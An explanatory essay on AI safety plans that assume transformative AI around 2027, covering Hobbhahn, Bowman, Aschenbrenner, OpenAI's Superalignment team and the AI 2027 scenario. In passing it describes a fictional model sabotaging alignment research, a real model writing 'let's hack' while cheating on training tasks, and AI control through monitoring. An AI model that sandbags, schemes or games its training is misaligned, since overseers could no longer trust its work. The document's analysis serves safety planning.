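# AI safety plans written for transformative AI arriving around 2027

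## What a short-timeline plan is, and the terms it uses

A short-timeline plan is an AI safety plan that assumes AI able to do the work of top researchers will arrive within about three years. Most such plans date from 2023 to 2025, when some people in and around the leading AI companies thought 2027 was a plausible date. The plainest statement of the problem is Marius Hobbhahn's *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025). Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, imagined a company that fully believed it would build AGI (artificial general intelligence) by 2027. He asked what he should tell the company to do if it would carry out any plan he gave it but would not accept more than three months' delay.

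He made suggestions but thought they were nowhere near sufficient, and he worried that the companies had published so little that would count as an answer.

Hobbhahn's own median date for transformative AI was 2027. He argued that there should be a plan for that date even among people who expect a longer wait, as long as they give it more than about a 10% chance.

### What a near date does to a plan

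A short-timeline plan leaves out anything that would take longer than the time left, however valuable it would have been. Hobbhahn thought that a company with two or three years to go probably could not put in place every defence against the most capable state hackers, so it would have to choose among them. He gave basic research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) a low priority because waiting for it to succeed was too risky, though he wanted it to continue. He assumed there would be no major treaty and no large new law in the United States or Britain. He also did not expect AI companies to have the kind of safety culture found, if anywhere, in militaries, though he would have liked them to.

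Some of the work left out of a short-timeline plan cannot be added later, because it has to start before AI begins to improve itself quickly. The research organisation Forethought gives two examples in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, making agreements to share power after AGI and fixing slow-moving institutions. Anyone who leaves this work out is betting that the world can manage without it or that someone else is doing it.

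Other work has to start earlier for the same reason. If a job takes two years and the company has two and a half, the job has to start now, even if nobody will need the result until the end. Hobbhahn saw this problem in security, where the defences a company needs when it automates its own research may take years to build but do not feel urgent today.

The three-month limit on delay is separate from the date, which restricts what a company can prepare. The limit rules out many possible responses to a problem, such as stopping for a year to study a model the company no longer trusts. Hobbhahn adopted it as a pessimistic assumption that nobody would be willing to stop racing.

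### Terms for what the AI can do

Transformative AI is AI that matches today's human workers at nearly all remote knowledge work, including AI research. In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic, describes it as a drop-in replacement for people in every job they can do remotely. He meant that it could take over a research engineer's whole job, not just the tedious parts. Other writers use "AGI" for roughly the same thing.

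Two narrower milestones come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give it up. A superhuman AI researcher is AI that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers working without AI. *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that the difference is research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. An automated coder can build and run an experiment that a person has picked, but it doesn't need the taste to pick one itself.

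Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The program AlphaGo far surpassed human players at Go, and a superintelligence would have a similar lead in everything from physics to diplomacy.

An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI ability once AI does most of the research that improves AI. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all intellectual activities could design even better machines. In *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms alone had been making AI training more efficient by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. Ten years at that rate would make training 100,000 times more efficient, a gain of five orders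 of magnitude. If automated researchers made the same discoveries ten times as fast, the decade's gain would arrive in one year.

Aschenbrenner thought the most serious obstacle to this was compute, the computing power used to train, run and experiment on AI. The compute to train OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and adding researchers does not add compute. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story about a fictional company named OpenBrain, gives an example of limited gains from added labour. In March 2027, OpenBrain has AI labour equal to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at thirty times human speed, but its algorithmic progress is only four times as fast because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding.

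A lead is how much time one company or country is ahead of its nearest rival. OpenBrain has a two-month lead over its Chinese competitor when its safety team asks it to stop using a suspect model, so it could pause for roughly two months without losing first place.

### Terms for whether anyone can trust it

Bowman uses "alignment" narrowly, to mean that developers can confidently steer the behaviour of the systems they deploy. Automated alignment research means using AI systems to do the research that makes later AI systems safe. Bowman's heading for the period when this happens is "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", and Hobbhahn hoped that automated research might fit a hundred years of human safety research into less than one. Short timelines make the idea attractive because people will not have time to do the work themselves.

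The risk in handing safety research to an AI is scheming, which means hiding its aims from the people overseeing it in order to pursue them. In *AI 2027*, a model named Agent-4 deliberately does poor work on the small part of alignment research that might expose it, and does the rest properly. A company that relies on such a model for safety research gets a lot of output that doesn't make its AI any safer. For that reason, one of Hobbhahn's two minimum requirements is that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research should not be scheming successfully.

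A model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts, is one place to look for evidence. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite a real case in which OpenAI researchers caught a model cheating on its training tasks, in part because it had written "let's hack" in its reasoning. AI control refers to safeguards intended to prevent serious harm even if the model is trying to cause it, much as a bank limits what any one cashier can take without first checking whether the cashier is honest.

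Companies write some of this down in a responsible scaling policy, a set of published rules that tie safeguards to their models' abilities. Bowman wrote in 2024 that under Anthropic's version, the company tests how much harm a model could do without safeguards, and pauses deployment, further scaling or both if it cannot show that its safeguards deal with the risk.

### Model weights and RAND's five security levels

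None of these safeguards helps much if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies the weights has the model and can remove whatever restrictions the developer put on its use. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies copy the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 in under two hours, and China's leading company is soon running Agent-2 for its own research.

Most discussion of how well a company guards its weights uses a scale from the American research organisation RAND, which published it in May 2024. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from password guessing to bribery and armed break-in, and set five security levels according to the attacker that each should keep out:

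- SL1 is for amateurs: hobbyist hackers, and more experienced ones who attack at random.
- SL2 is for professionals who are not trying especially hard. These include individual hackers for hire, and capable groups so long as the target is a low priority for them.
- SL3 is for crime syndicates and insiders, a mixed group that takes in famous criminal hackers, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees.
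- SL4 is for the standard operations of the leading state hackers, the sort that the top countries can mount more than a hundred times a year.
- SL5 is for the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

The levels are cumulative. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. RAND writes that a system at one of the first four levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, but only that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 not yet possible and thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security agencies. Its researchers had interviewed 32 experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state determined to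 steal the weights.

Some measures for the higher levels could take years, which matters a good deal for a plan that assumes a date of 2027. RAND generally recommends that a company get one level working well before spending heavily on the next. But if a company must climb several levels in a few years, RAND suggests that it identify the slow measures at the higher levels and start on them in parallel.

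Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASL-2, ASL-3 and so on), which are easily confused with RAND's security levels (SLs), rate how much protection a model needs against both misuse and theft. Bowman expected early transformative AI to need ASL-4 security, which would keep out all but the most sophisticated state attacks and is close to RAND's SL4.

RAND's scale covers only the theft of weights. A training method that a researcher can explain in a brief conversation needs different protection. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposed a parallel set of five levels for such secrets.

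### Forecasts, advice to companies and advice to governments

The works include forecasts told as stories, recommendations to a company, and recommendations to governments. These are easy to confuse, particularly because a scenario, a dated story of how events could go, can be used either to predict or to advise.

*AI 2027* is a forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that it "is not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal is predictive accuracy. They repeat the warning for the more hopeful of its two endings, in which OpenBrain slows down. They think slowing down is better than racing, but they do not endorse many of the other choices in either ending. OpenBrain follows an alignment plan that Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever published at OpenAI in 2023. This is a guess about what a company would do rather than a recommendation. Likewise, Chinese overtures about arms control lead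 nowhere in the summer of 2027 because the authors thought that outcome likely.

Bowman wrote recommendations for Anthropic, or another developer in a similar position, and made clear that none of them was a commitment on Anthropic's behalf. Hobbhahn's recommendations were for any company trying to build AGI.

Like *AI 2027*, *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) is a story by the AI Futures Project, but it is meant as a recommendation to governments. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence by ten years. The group describes the story as what should happen, rather than what will happen. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote *AI 2027* to make it more readable, calls the new story a wish list in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

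Aschenbrenner's essays in *Situational Awareness* (2024) are hard to classify because they combine predictions with recommendations. He predicts AGI by 2027 and some form of American government project by 2027 or 2028, and he argues that the country's AI companies must secure their secrets and that the free world must stay ahead of China.

| Date | Work | Author | Kind | Key milestone and expected date | Addressed to |
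|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI's alignment programme | Leike and Sutskever | A company's plan for itself | Programme to run four years, to mid-2027 | OpenAI |
| June 2024 | *Situational Awareness* | Aschenbrenner | Forecast mixed with recommendations | AGI by 2027 | US government and AI companies |
| September 2024 | *The Checklist* | Bowman | Recommendation to a company | Transformative AI, probably by 2030 | Anthropic or a similar developer |
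| January 2025 | *What's the short timeline plan?* | Hobbhahn | Recommendation to companies | AI that can replace a top researcher, 2027 | Companies building AGI |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Forecast told as a story | Superhuman AI researcher, August 2027; superintelligence, December 2027 | General readers |
| July 2026 | *AI 2040* | AI Futures Project | Recommendation told as a story | Superintelligence in 2030 without a deal, 2040 with one | US and Chinese governments |

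### Why 2027

The case for 2027 rested mostly on extending trends. Aschenbrenner noted that four years of growth in compute, better algorithms and the step from chatbots to agents had taken models from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2) to that of a smart high-schooler (GPT-4), and he expected another jump of that size by 2027. Hobbhahn added that AI companies expected such dates, as did former employees, who had less reason to exaggerate, and that he saw no fundamental obstacle. Kokotajlo and colleagues relied on data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of coding tasks AI can handle by how long they would take a skilled person. That length had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since. If the doubling kept speeding up, AI would by March 2027 succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person years. Kokotajlo and colleagues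 considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later and their forecasts have since changed.

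## July 2023 to June 2024: OpenAI's four-year programme and Situational Awareness

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, was among the first to plan in detail for transformative AI arriving very soon. In essays from 2022, he asked how a company might align such a system. He assumed that the key events would happen in a world much like the present one, and worked out what the people involved should do. He imagined a company, Magma, that expected to be able to build transformative AI within a year. Magma then had between six months and two years to make the system safe before a competitor was likely to deploy one.

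By 2023 Karnofsky had what he called a playbook. He avoided the word "plan" because it implied that failure was certain unless several unlikely things all went right, and he thought the world had some real chance of avoiding disaster even with little extra effort. The playbook had four parts: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and information security. Each could help even if the others went badly. For example, a careful company with a lead of several months could use its first human-level systems to do alignment research and produce convincing demonstrations of the danger. Karnofsky disclosed that his wife was president of Anthropic and owned shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He thought the United States could impose international standards without a treaty, through sanctions or even cyberattacks.

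### OpenAI's Superalignment programme

In July 2023 OpenAI started a programme based on the idea of using AI for alignment research. Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, announced a "Superalignment" team that would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, by mid-2027. Most of OpenAI's existing alignment team joined, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

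The main problem was supervision. Companies mostly teach chatbots to behave through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This method breaks down once the raters can no longer tell good answers from bad ones. *AISN #14*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, explained at the time that a superintelligent system might even deceive people into rating it well.

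OpenAI's answer was to automate the supervision. The team would build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level and run it on vast amounts of compute. That system would align a somewhat more capable one, which would align the next, and so on up to superintelligence. To get the first system right, Leike and Sutskever proposed to develop a training method that did not depend on people understanding every answer, then check the resulting model for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings. They would test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether these methods caught them. The first automated researcher matters most because people have to judge it without any trustworthy AI to help them, and if it is untrustworthy, so is every later system that it helps to align.

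OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, for use over the four years. Leike said this was "not a small amount", and *AISN #14* called it the largest commitment by any leading AI company or government. But the team's share of OpenAI's total compute would shrink as the company bought more. If the total grew about threefold a year, the promised compute would be around 0.2% of OpenAI's supply in 2027.

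The programme lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Sutskever said on leaving that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI safely. Leike wrote on X that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities, that his team had struggled to get compute, and that safety had come second to products. Citing people familiar with the team, Fortune reported the same month that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% and had repeatedly turned down requests for more chips.

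These accounts come from one side of a dispute, but they agree that the trouble was resources and priorities. The team broke up well before anyone could tell whether an automated alignment researcher was feasible. The programme depended on OpenAI continuing to set aside compute that its product teams also wanted, and nobody outside the company could force it to do so.

### Aschenbrenner leaves OpenAI

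In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had been a member of its Superalignment team. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says he was fired for asking outside experts to comment on a safety research document, which OpenAI regarded as leaking sensitive information. A course page from Aalborg University says he was fired after raising security concerns. In June he published *Situational Awareness*, 165 pages of essays dedicated to Sutskever.

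Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence by 2030 and argued that whoever got it first would have a decisive military advantage. In an interview quoted in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), he said that the survival of both liberal democracy and the Chinese Communist Party was at stake. His safety proposals follow from this view, so they concern espionage and the American government as much as machine learning.

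### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner based his forecast on estimates of how much the inputs to AI had grown between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and how much more they would grow by the end of 2027. He measured this growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

Compute is the easiest input to measure. Training GPT-4 took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much raw compute as training GPT-2, according to estimates from the research group Epoch AI. Over the longer term, training compute had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, and Aschenbrenner thought spending on chips would sustain that growth. He considered two more orders of magnitude very likely by the end of 2027, which would require a cluster of chips costing tens of billions of dollars. He thought three were plausible, with a cluster costing over $100 billion.

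Aschenbrenner treated an algorithm that needed a tenth of the compute as equivalent to having ten times as much compute. He estimated that algorithms improved by half an order of magnitude a year, or about threefold. The best evidence for this rate came from image recognition between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with more uncertainty. The leading companies had stopped publishing their methods, so for recent years he relied partly on prices. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, was nearly as capable as the original GPT-4 at less than a fiftieth of the price.

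He called the other gains "unhobbling", meaning removing obvious handicaps that keep a model from using abilities it already has. Early chatbots had to answer a maths problem immediately. Letting them write out their working first could help as much as a tenfold increase in compute. On a set of METR's tests for agents, the basic GPT-4 model succeeded 5% of the time, the version OpenAI released 20%, and a version with further training and better tools nearly 40%.

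| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude | 2 very likely, 3 plausible |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling | From raw text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

If GPT-4 took three months to train, a 100,000-fold increase would let a leading company in 2027 train an equally good model in about a minute. Aschenbrenner thought an increase of that size would probably produce a model able to do the work of an AI researcher.

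Aschenbrenner's best guess of five orders of magnitude, the headline factor of 100,000, is a bit optimistic by his own figures. Half an order of magnitude a year from compute and the same from algorithms makes four in four years. Reaching five would take closer to three orders of magnitude from compute, which he called plausible, or faster progress in algorithms than he expected. His error bars are wide enough that his argument survives the difference.

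Situational Awareness attributes much of the progress from a chatbot to a replacement for an employee to unhobbling. Aschenbrenner thought that the models of 2024 lacked three things: background knowledge of the job, the ability to use a computer as a person does, and the ability to think about one problem for a long time. He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens (short pieces of text) a minute, and estimated that GPT-4 could think coherently for only a few minutes at that rate, while millions of tokens would be equivalent to months of work. This was one of his better guesses. Within months OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and The New Atlantis calculated that its output limit of 100,000 tokens was equivalent to about two working days at his rate.

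Aschenbrenner saw a real chance that progress would stall for lack of data, and he took this threat to the trend particularly seriously. Meta's Llama 3 had trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, while a large public copy of the internet contained only about 30 trillion without duplicates. He still expected companies to solve the problem, perhaps by having models generate their own practice material, much as AlphaGo improved by playing against itself. He based this partly on the confidence of people inside the companies and partly on deep learning having overcome earlier obstacles.

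He put so much weight on the 2020s because effective compute was growing unusually fast, by about ten orders of magnitude over the decade. Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI requires, he argued, so the uncertainty should be spread over orders of magnitude rather than years. Growth was so fast because companies had gone from spending a million dollars on a model to planning clusters worth hundreds of billions, an increase that can happen only once. If AGI did not arrive within five to ten years, he thought, it might be a long way off.

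### From AGI to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner estimated how many automated researchers a company with AGI could run. He expected the industry to have tens of millions of chips by 2027. A chip rented for about a dollar an hour, and a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens of GPT-4's output, so the chips could produce around a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, that output matches about 170 million people, which he rounded up to 200 million. He reserved half the chips for experiments, which left the equivalent of 100 million researchers, at a time when a leading company had a few hundred.

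Because compute would limit this enormous workforce of automated researchers, Aschenbrenner assumed only a tenfold speed-up in algorithms, but even that is questionable. His friend James Bradbury pointed out that tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning and contribute little to progress at the leading companies, presumably because they lack compute. Aschenbrenner replied that few academics work on the relevant problems or know the companies' unpublished methods, and that automated researchers would waste much less compute on bugs and badly chosen experiments. Colleagues at AI companies agreed that avoiding this waste would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. A tenfold speed-up is at the top of that range, so his assumption also depends on automated researchers having much better intuitions than people about which experiments to run.

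Another worry is that ideas get harder to find. Aschenbrenner answered this with a rough calculation. Algorithms had improved about a hundredfold in four years, while the number of people working on them at a leading company had grown perhaps tenfold. If each hundredfold improvement lets a company run a hundred times as many automated researchers, and the next improvement takes only ten times as much effort, progress keeps accelerating. The growth in staff was a guess, though, and he admitted he could not say how far the process would go.

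In his slower schedule, AI speeds up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, and by three times or more a year later, when it can do over 90% of the work. The speed-up reaches tenfold in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence follows soon after. In his faster schedule, AGI arrives in 2027 and superintelligence in 2028.

### Step one: protect the weights and the secrets

Security comes first because a theft would undo the rest of the plan. If China stole an automated researcher just before an intelligence explosion, it could start an intelligence explosion of its own, and the United States would lose its lead.

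Aschenbrenner thought that companies had some time to learn to protect weights, because stealing GPT-4 would not have helped China very much. He considered protecting algorithms more urgent, because researchers were already working on methods to get past the shortage of data, and he expected them to succeed within a year or two. Keeping those methods secret could be worth as much as having a cluster ten to a hundred times larger. Yet thousands of people had access to important secrets, and the companies hardly checked their backgrounds. He cited the American indictment of an engineer at Google, which he thought probably had the best security of any of the companies. The engineer allegedly copied code into the Apple Notes app, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account.

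Aschenbrenner wanted AI companies to start with the security measures that well-run private firms already use. Some trading firms manage to keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. He thought only a few dozen people at each AI company really needed the details of a given breakthrough, so the company could vet and monitor them closely.

The harder measures were for the time when China made stealing AGI its top priority. They included:

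- data centres with no connection to outside networks and the physical protection of a military base, both for training models and for running them;
- government security clearances, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave for the researchers, who would all work in secure rooms of the kind that intelligence agencies use;
- approval from several people before anyone could run any code;
- regular attempted break-ins by the National Security Agency, to find weaknesses.

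Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in Situational Awareness that a private company could not provide this security alone. A security expert had told him that even after a crash programme by a company, China would probably still be able to steal the weights if that was its top priority. The expert thought that getting the chance of theft below 10% would more or less require a government project. Aschenbrenner also thought the work would take years, so it had to start at once.

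Some people in the industry objected that strict security would slow American research. Aschenbrenner replied that working at 90% of the current speed with the secrets safe was much better than working at full speed and having everything stolen. But he recognized that no company would accept the slowdown by itself, because it would lose ground to its American competitors while the whole country shared the benefit.

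### Step two: align the first systems, then let them take over the research

Aschenbrenner's alignment plan kept most of the Superalignment programme. He did not think people could align a true superintelligence directly, and compared the attempt to a first-grader supervising someone with a doctorate. He expected the first systems able to automate AI research to be easier to align. They would be better than people at some things, such as coding, but would still resemble existing models. He suggested that their supervisor would be more like a bright high-school student. He proposed that people align these "somewhat superhuman" systems themselves and then have them work out how to align the next ones.

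He called this the default plan for muddling through, and listed several lines of research that might get people past the first stage. Judging work is usually easier than doing it, so experts can catch much of the bad behaviour in systems somewhat cleverer than they are. AI assistants can help by pointing to the one suspicious line in a million lines of code. He was less hopeful that assistants would help when a model has ideas that people cannot follow at all.

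For those cases he placed more hope in generalisation, the possibility that a model trained to be honest on questions people can check might also be honest on questions they cannot. He and his colleagues at OpenAI had tested a version of this by having a small model supervise the training of a larger one. In one example, GPT-2 stood in for the human and GPT-4 for the superintelligence. The large model recovered some but not all of the ability it would have shown under a better supervisor. The result is encouraging, but unlike a scheming model, the large model in the experiment had no reason to mislead its supervisor.

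Aschenbrenner also thought interpretability could help. A full account of a large model's workings might be out of reach, he thought, so he preferred simpler tools such as an AI "lie detector" that looks for the internal signs of a false statement. He thought reading the chain of thought was badly neglected. Developers would have to make sure that the reasoning stayed in plain English and reflected what the model was doing, and he expected this to work for the first AGIs but not for superintelligence. He also wanted researchers to plant hidden faults in models to find out whether safety training removed them.

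Once automated researchers took over, Aschenbrenner wanted companies to be willing to give a large fraction of their compute to alignment, and to have very high confidence in their methods before scaling up by each further order of magnitude. He expected some alignment failures anyway, so he proposed further layers of defence. A company would keep its most capable systems on an isolated cluster and use trusted models to monitor less trusted ones, perhaps using as much compute for monitoring as for the work itself. It might leave biology and chemistry out of the training data. It would also delay training models by trial and error on long tasks for as long as possible, because this seemed the most likely way to give them dangerous long-term goals.

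Aschenbrenner was optimistic about the first stage but frightened by the second. Within a year, a company might go from systems whose failures are embarrassing to ones whose failures are catastrophic, while relying on automated researchers whose honesty it could not fully check. In a footnote he conceded that muddling through was in some sense a terrible plan, given the stakes. He also doubted that the companies would carry it out, because none had yet shown much willingness to make large sacrifices for safety. He had good reason for doubt, having just worked on a team that reportedly never received the compute it was promised.

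### Step three: a lead over China, with the treaty left until later

Aschenbrenner wanted the time for this careful work to come from a lead over China. With a two-year lead, the United States could stop for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure of its alignment methods, but with a two-month lead it would have no margin and would almost certainly race ahead. Several of the later plans share the difficulty that a country may not be able both to keep a lead and to use it for safety work.

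Aschenbrenner thought China could still compete. It could make chips that were good enough, though more expensive, and in the previous ten years it had built about as much new electrical capacity as the United States has in total. If it also stole the algorithms, it could catch up, which was another reason his plan began with security.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, his chapter on China, Aschenbrenner called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that if the US and Chinese governments took AI seriously enough to fear it, they would also see that falling a few months behind could mean falling behind for good. Each would be tempted to break the treaty and race ahead, and would fear that the other would do so first.

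Aschenbrenner thought nuclear arms control worked in the 1980s partly because it left each side with thousands of warheads, so a country that secretly built some more would gain little. He argued that agreements are much less stable when they cut weapons to very low numbers or when the technology is changing quickly, and gave the naval limits between the world wars as an example. With AI, he thought a secret crash programme might give a country a decisive advantage within months.

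This argument is strongest once AGI exists, when a government could break an agreement using the chips it already has. It is weaker before then, because the training clusters needed would be hard to build in secret. Aschenbrenner expected those of 2028 to use as much power as a small or medium-sized American state.

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to offer China and other rivals a deal once it was clear that it would win decisively. America and its allies would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it against their rivals or interfere in their affairs. In return, the rivals would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments and accept limits on uses with military potential. His model was the nuclear non-proliferation system, in which countries without nuclear weapons got help with civilian nuclear power in exchange for not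 acquiring them, and American military strength backed the arrangement.

The order of events is the most questionable part of Aschenbrenner's plan. Rivals would get the offer of a deal only when they were about to lose for good, which by his own account is also when they would have the strongest reason to attack. He wrote that the incentives for a first strike would at least initially be "tremendous", because a country that was behind would have only a short time to disable the leader's data centres. He hoped that a generous deal would prevent such attempts. But China would have to believe that a country about to gain total military superiority would keep its promises, and he did not explain what would make them credible.

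### Step four: a government project by 2027 or 2028

Aschenbrenner's plan, like Hobbhahn's later one, did not depend on a treaty in the crucial years, but it relied on the state for almost everything else. He thought only a government could provide the security, keep the lead, decide when to use it and negotiate with China.

He presented this mainly as a prediction. In the chapter *The Project*, he expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, after a frightening demonstration of what AI can do or the discovery of Chinese spies in the leading companies. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site between late 2026 and 2028. He compared the slow start he expected to that of the atomic bomb project, for which the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000. He compared the sudden change of pace to the response to Covid in March 2020, when Congress approved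 trillions of dollars within weeks.

Aschenbrenner thought the government was more likely to form a joint venture with AI companies and cloud providers than to nationalise them. The companies would merge more or less voluntarily and work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He wanted Congress to oversee the venture and suggested that the Senate confirm its senior officials. Allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would join, on the model of the secret wartime agreement between Churchill and Roosevelt to pool their work on the atomic bomb. By December 2026 the leading American AI companies had not merged.

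He preferred this to private development for several reasons. The head of a company that controlled superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He wrote that AI companies' special arrangements for governing themselves had collapsed at their first test, while democratic control of the armed forces has a much longer record. Private companies would also have trouble agreeing to slow down.

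In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that ordinary regulation would be too slow. He thought it might work if AI developed gradually, but that an intelligence explosion would be more like fighting a war, with the situation changing every week. Officials might have to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months because some safety measurements looked ambiguous, just as they received intelligence reports that China had stolen the weights.

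Aschenbrenner admits in the chapter that he was not confident the government would be competent at this, but he argues that leaving it to start-ups would be worse. He says little about how the project would make decisions, and complains that hardly anyone had worked on the question. This is a large gap, because his plan takes the hardest safety decisions away from companies he distrusted and gives them to an organisation that did not exist, and that could be run by people who care much more about beating China than about alignment.

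### Objections to the forecast

Two months later, *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), an article for the website Lawfare, argued against the date. Kannegieter doubted the starting point. GPT-4 could beat most high-school students in exams but could not do many jobs that a competent teenager can, so he argued that putting people and models on one scale hid how they differ. Aschenbrenner had himself called the comparison difficult and flawed, but still used it. The objection is a good one, because the count of orders of magnitude measures what goes into a model, and only the comparison with schoolchildren turns that count into a forecast of what the model will be able to do.

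Kannegieter also argued that language models match patterns and do not reason. GPT-4 got fewer than one in ten sums right once the numbers had five digits. On ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, the best model in July 2024 scored 43%, against a human average of 84%. Later results have undermined this part of his case. An OpenAI model passed that human average in December 2024, and by 2026 AI was proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

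On data, he argued that Aschenbrenner had offered only faith that researchers would find a solution. Analysts expected good public text to run out around 2028, and much expert knowledge has never been written down. His criticism of the essay was fair, although the companies did then find other ways to keep improving their models.

The last objection concerned hallucinations, a word that appears once in the 165 pages. Kannegieter argued that an automated researcher that occasionally invents a result and then builds on it could soon be useless. This matters even more for alignment than for making models more capable, because running a model shows at once whether it is faster, while a false claim that it is safe might go unnoticed for a long time.

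Aschenbrenner had allowed for much of this. He wrote that progress could stall over data, or that unhobbling might produce only expert chatbots, but he argued that AGI by 2027 need not be certain for people to take it extremely seriously. This is a reasonable argument for preparing, but some of his proposals would be harmful if the date were wrong. Kannegieter warned that leaders who believed the contest would be over in three years could justify almost anything, citing the red scares and the domino theory. An extra ten years would allow time for safety research and for building trust between countries. Better security is worth having on either timetable, but an all-out race is much harder to defend if there is time for diplomacy.

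### Objections that he was provoking the race

Other critics were less concerned with the date than with the effect of the essays. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that his story about national security makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. It draws on the scholar Nathan Sears, who found that in the twentieth century governments often failed to remove threats to all humanity because they treated them as threats to the nation, which called for military strength and deterrence. Governments would have had more reason to co-operate if they had treated these dangers as threats to everyone.

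Aschenbrenner answered that the state would get involved whatever anyone wrote. He expected the US and Chinese governments to notice once AI companies were worth trillions and software engineers were losing their work to machines. In his view, the only open questions were when this would happen and how well the governments would handle it, and he preferred an early start to a panic. He also thought that China had an obvious path to catching up, and that it would be reckless to assume China would not take it.

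Aschenbrenner is probably right that governments would not have ignored superintelligence for long, but Situational Awareness goes well beyond that prediction. He also argues that the United States must win and that a government project is the only sane option. He calls it a "saving grace" that the Chinese leadership had not yet grasped the importance of AGI, which is an odd thing to write in a widely read essay that describes superintelligence as the most powerful weapon ever built. If both governments believed him, a treaty would be harder to reach, partly because he had told them it was hopeless.

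### His investment fund

Aschenbrenner also had money at stake. The New Atlantis notes that he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essays, and Kannegieter mentions that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for it using the same argument. Aalborg University identifies the fund as Situational Awareness LP and says it manages over $1.5 billion. Aschenbrenner writes in the essays that he had already bet heavily on the chipmaker Nvidia in early 2023.

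A fund of this kind does better if investors and governments believe that AGI is close and spend accordingly. This gives him a reason to sound confident about the date and to favour a huge data-centre building programme over a pause. He held similar views before he had a fund, and an investor who is wrong about AI also loses money, so his financial interest does not show that he was insincere. But it is a reason to check his figures, especially where he turns a range of three to six orders of magnitude into a single figure of 100,000.

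## September 2024 to January 2025: two plans for an AI company

Aschenbrenner wanted a government project to take over the hardest safety decisions. Three months later, on 3 September 2024, Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* listed what an AI company would have to get right if it kept making those decisions itself. The list is Bowman's own view of Anthropic's task. He had discussed it with colleagues across the company and expected most of them to disagree with at least a few of his main points.

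Bowman assumed that transformative AI would probably arrive before 2030, with business and politics still much as they were in 2024, and that systems well beyond human ability might follow within months or years. He also assumed that alignment takes real effort and gets harder as systems improve. He considered these assumptions plausible enough to plan for, but not certain.

### Bowman's three chapters

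Bowman divided the work into three chapters according to what the company's best models can do, so his list has no dates in it:

- Chapter 1 is preparation. It lasts until the company has transformative AI, and it has nineteen goals.
- Chapter 2 starts with the first transformative AI, which does much of the remaining safety research. It has six goals.
- Chapter 3 starts once the best models are broadly superhuman. It has no goals.

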